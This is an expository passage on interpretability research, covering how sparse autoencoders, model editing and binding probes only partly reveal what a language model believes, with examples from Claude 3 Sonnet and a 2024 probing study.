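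Current methods supply parts of the log. *Sparse autoencoders* break activations down into features, many of which seem to correspond to concepts. In one study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, about 100 of 34 million possible features were active at a time, and one feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. But we can't tell what a model believes from a list of active concepts. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know whether the model believes it, wants it or merely supposes it.

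Model editing can change what looks like a belief, but often does so inconsistently. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

A method that Jiahai Feng and colleagues published in 2024 comes closer to producing entries for a log. It uses one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. Together they can produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy" without a separate probe for each statement. The method works on small invented worlds, where the researchers choose the kinds of facts in advance and know who lives where.
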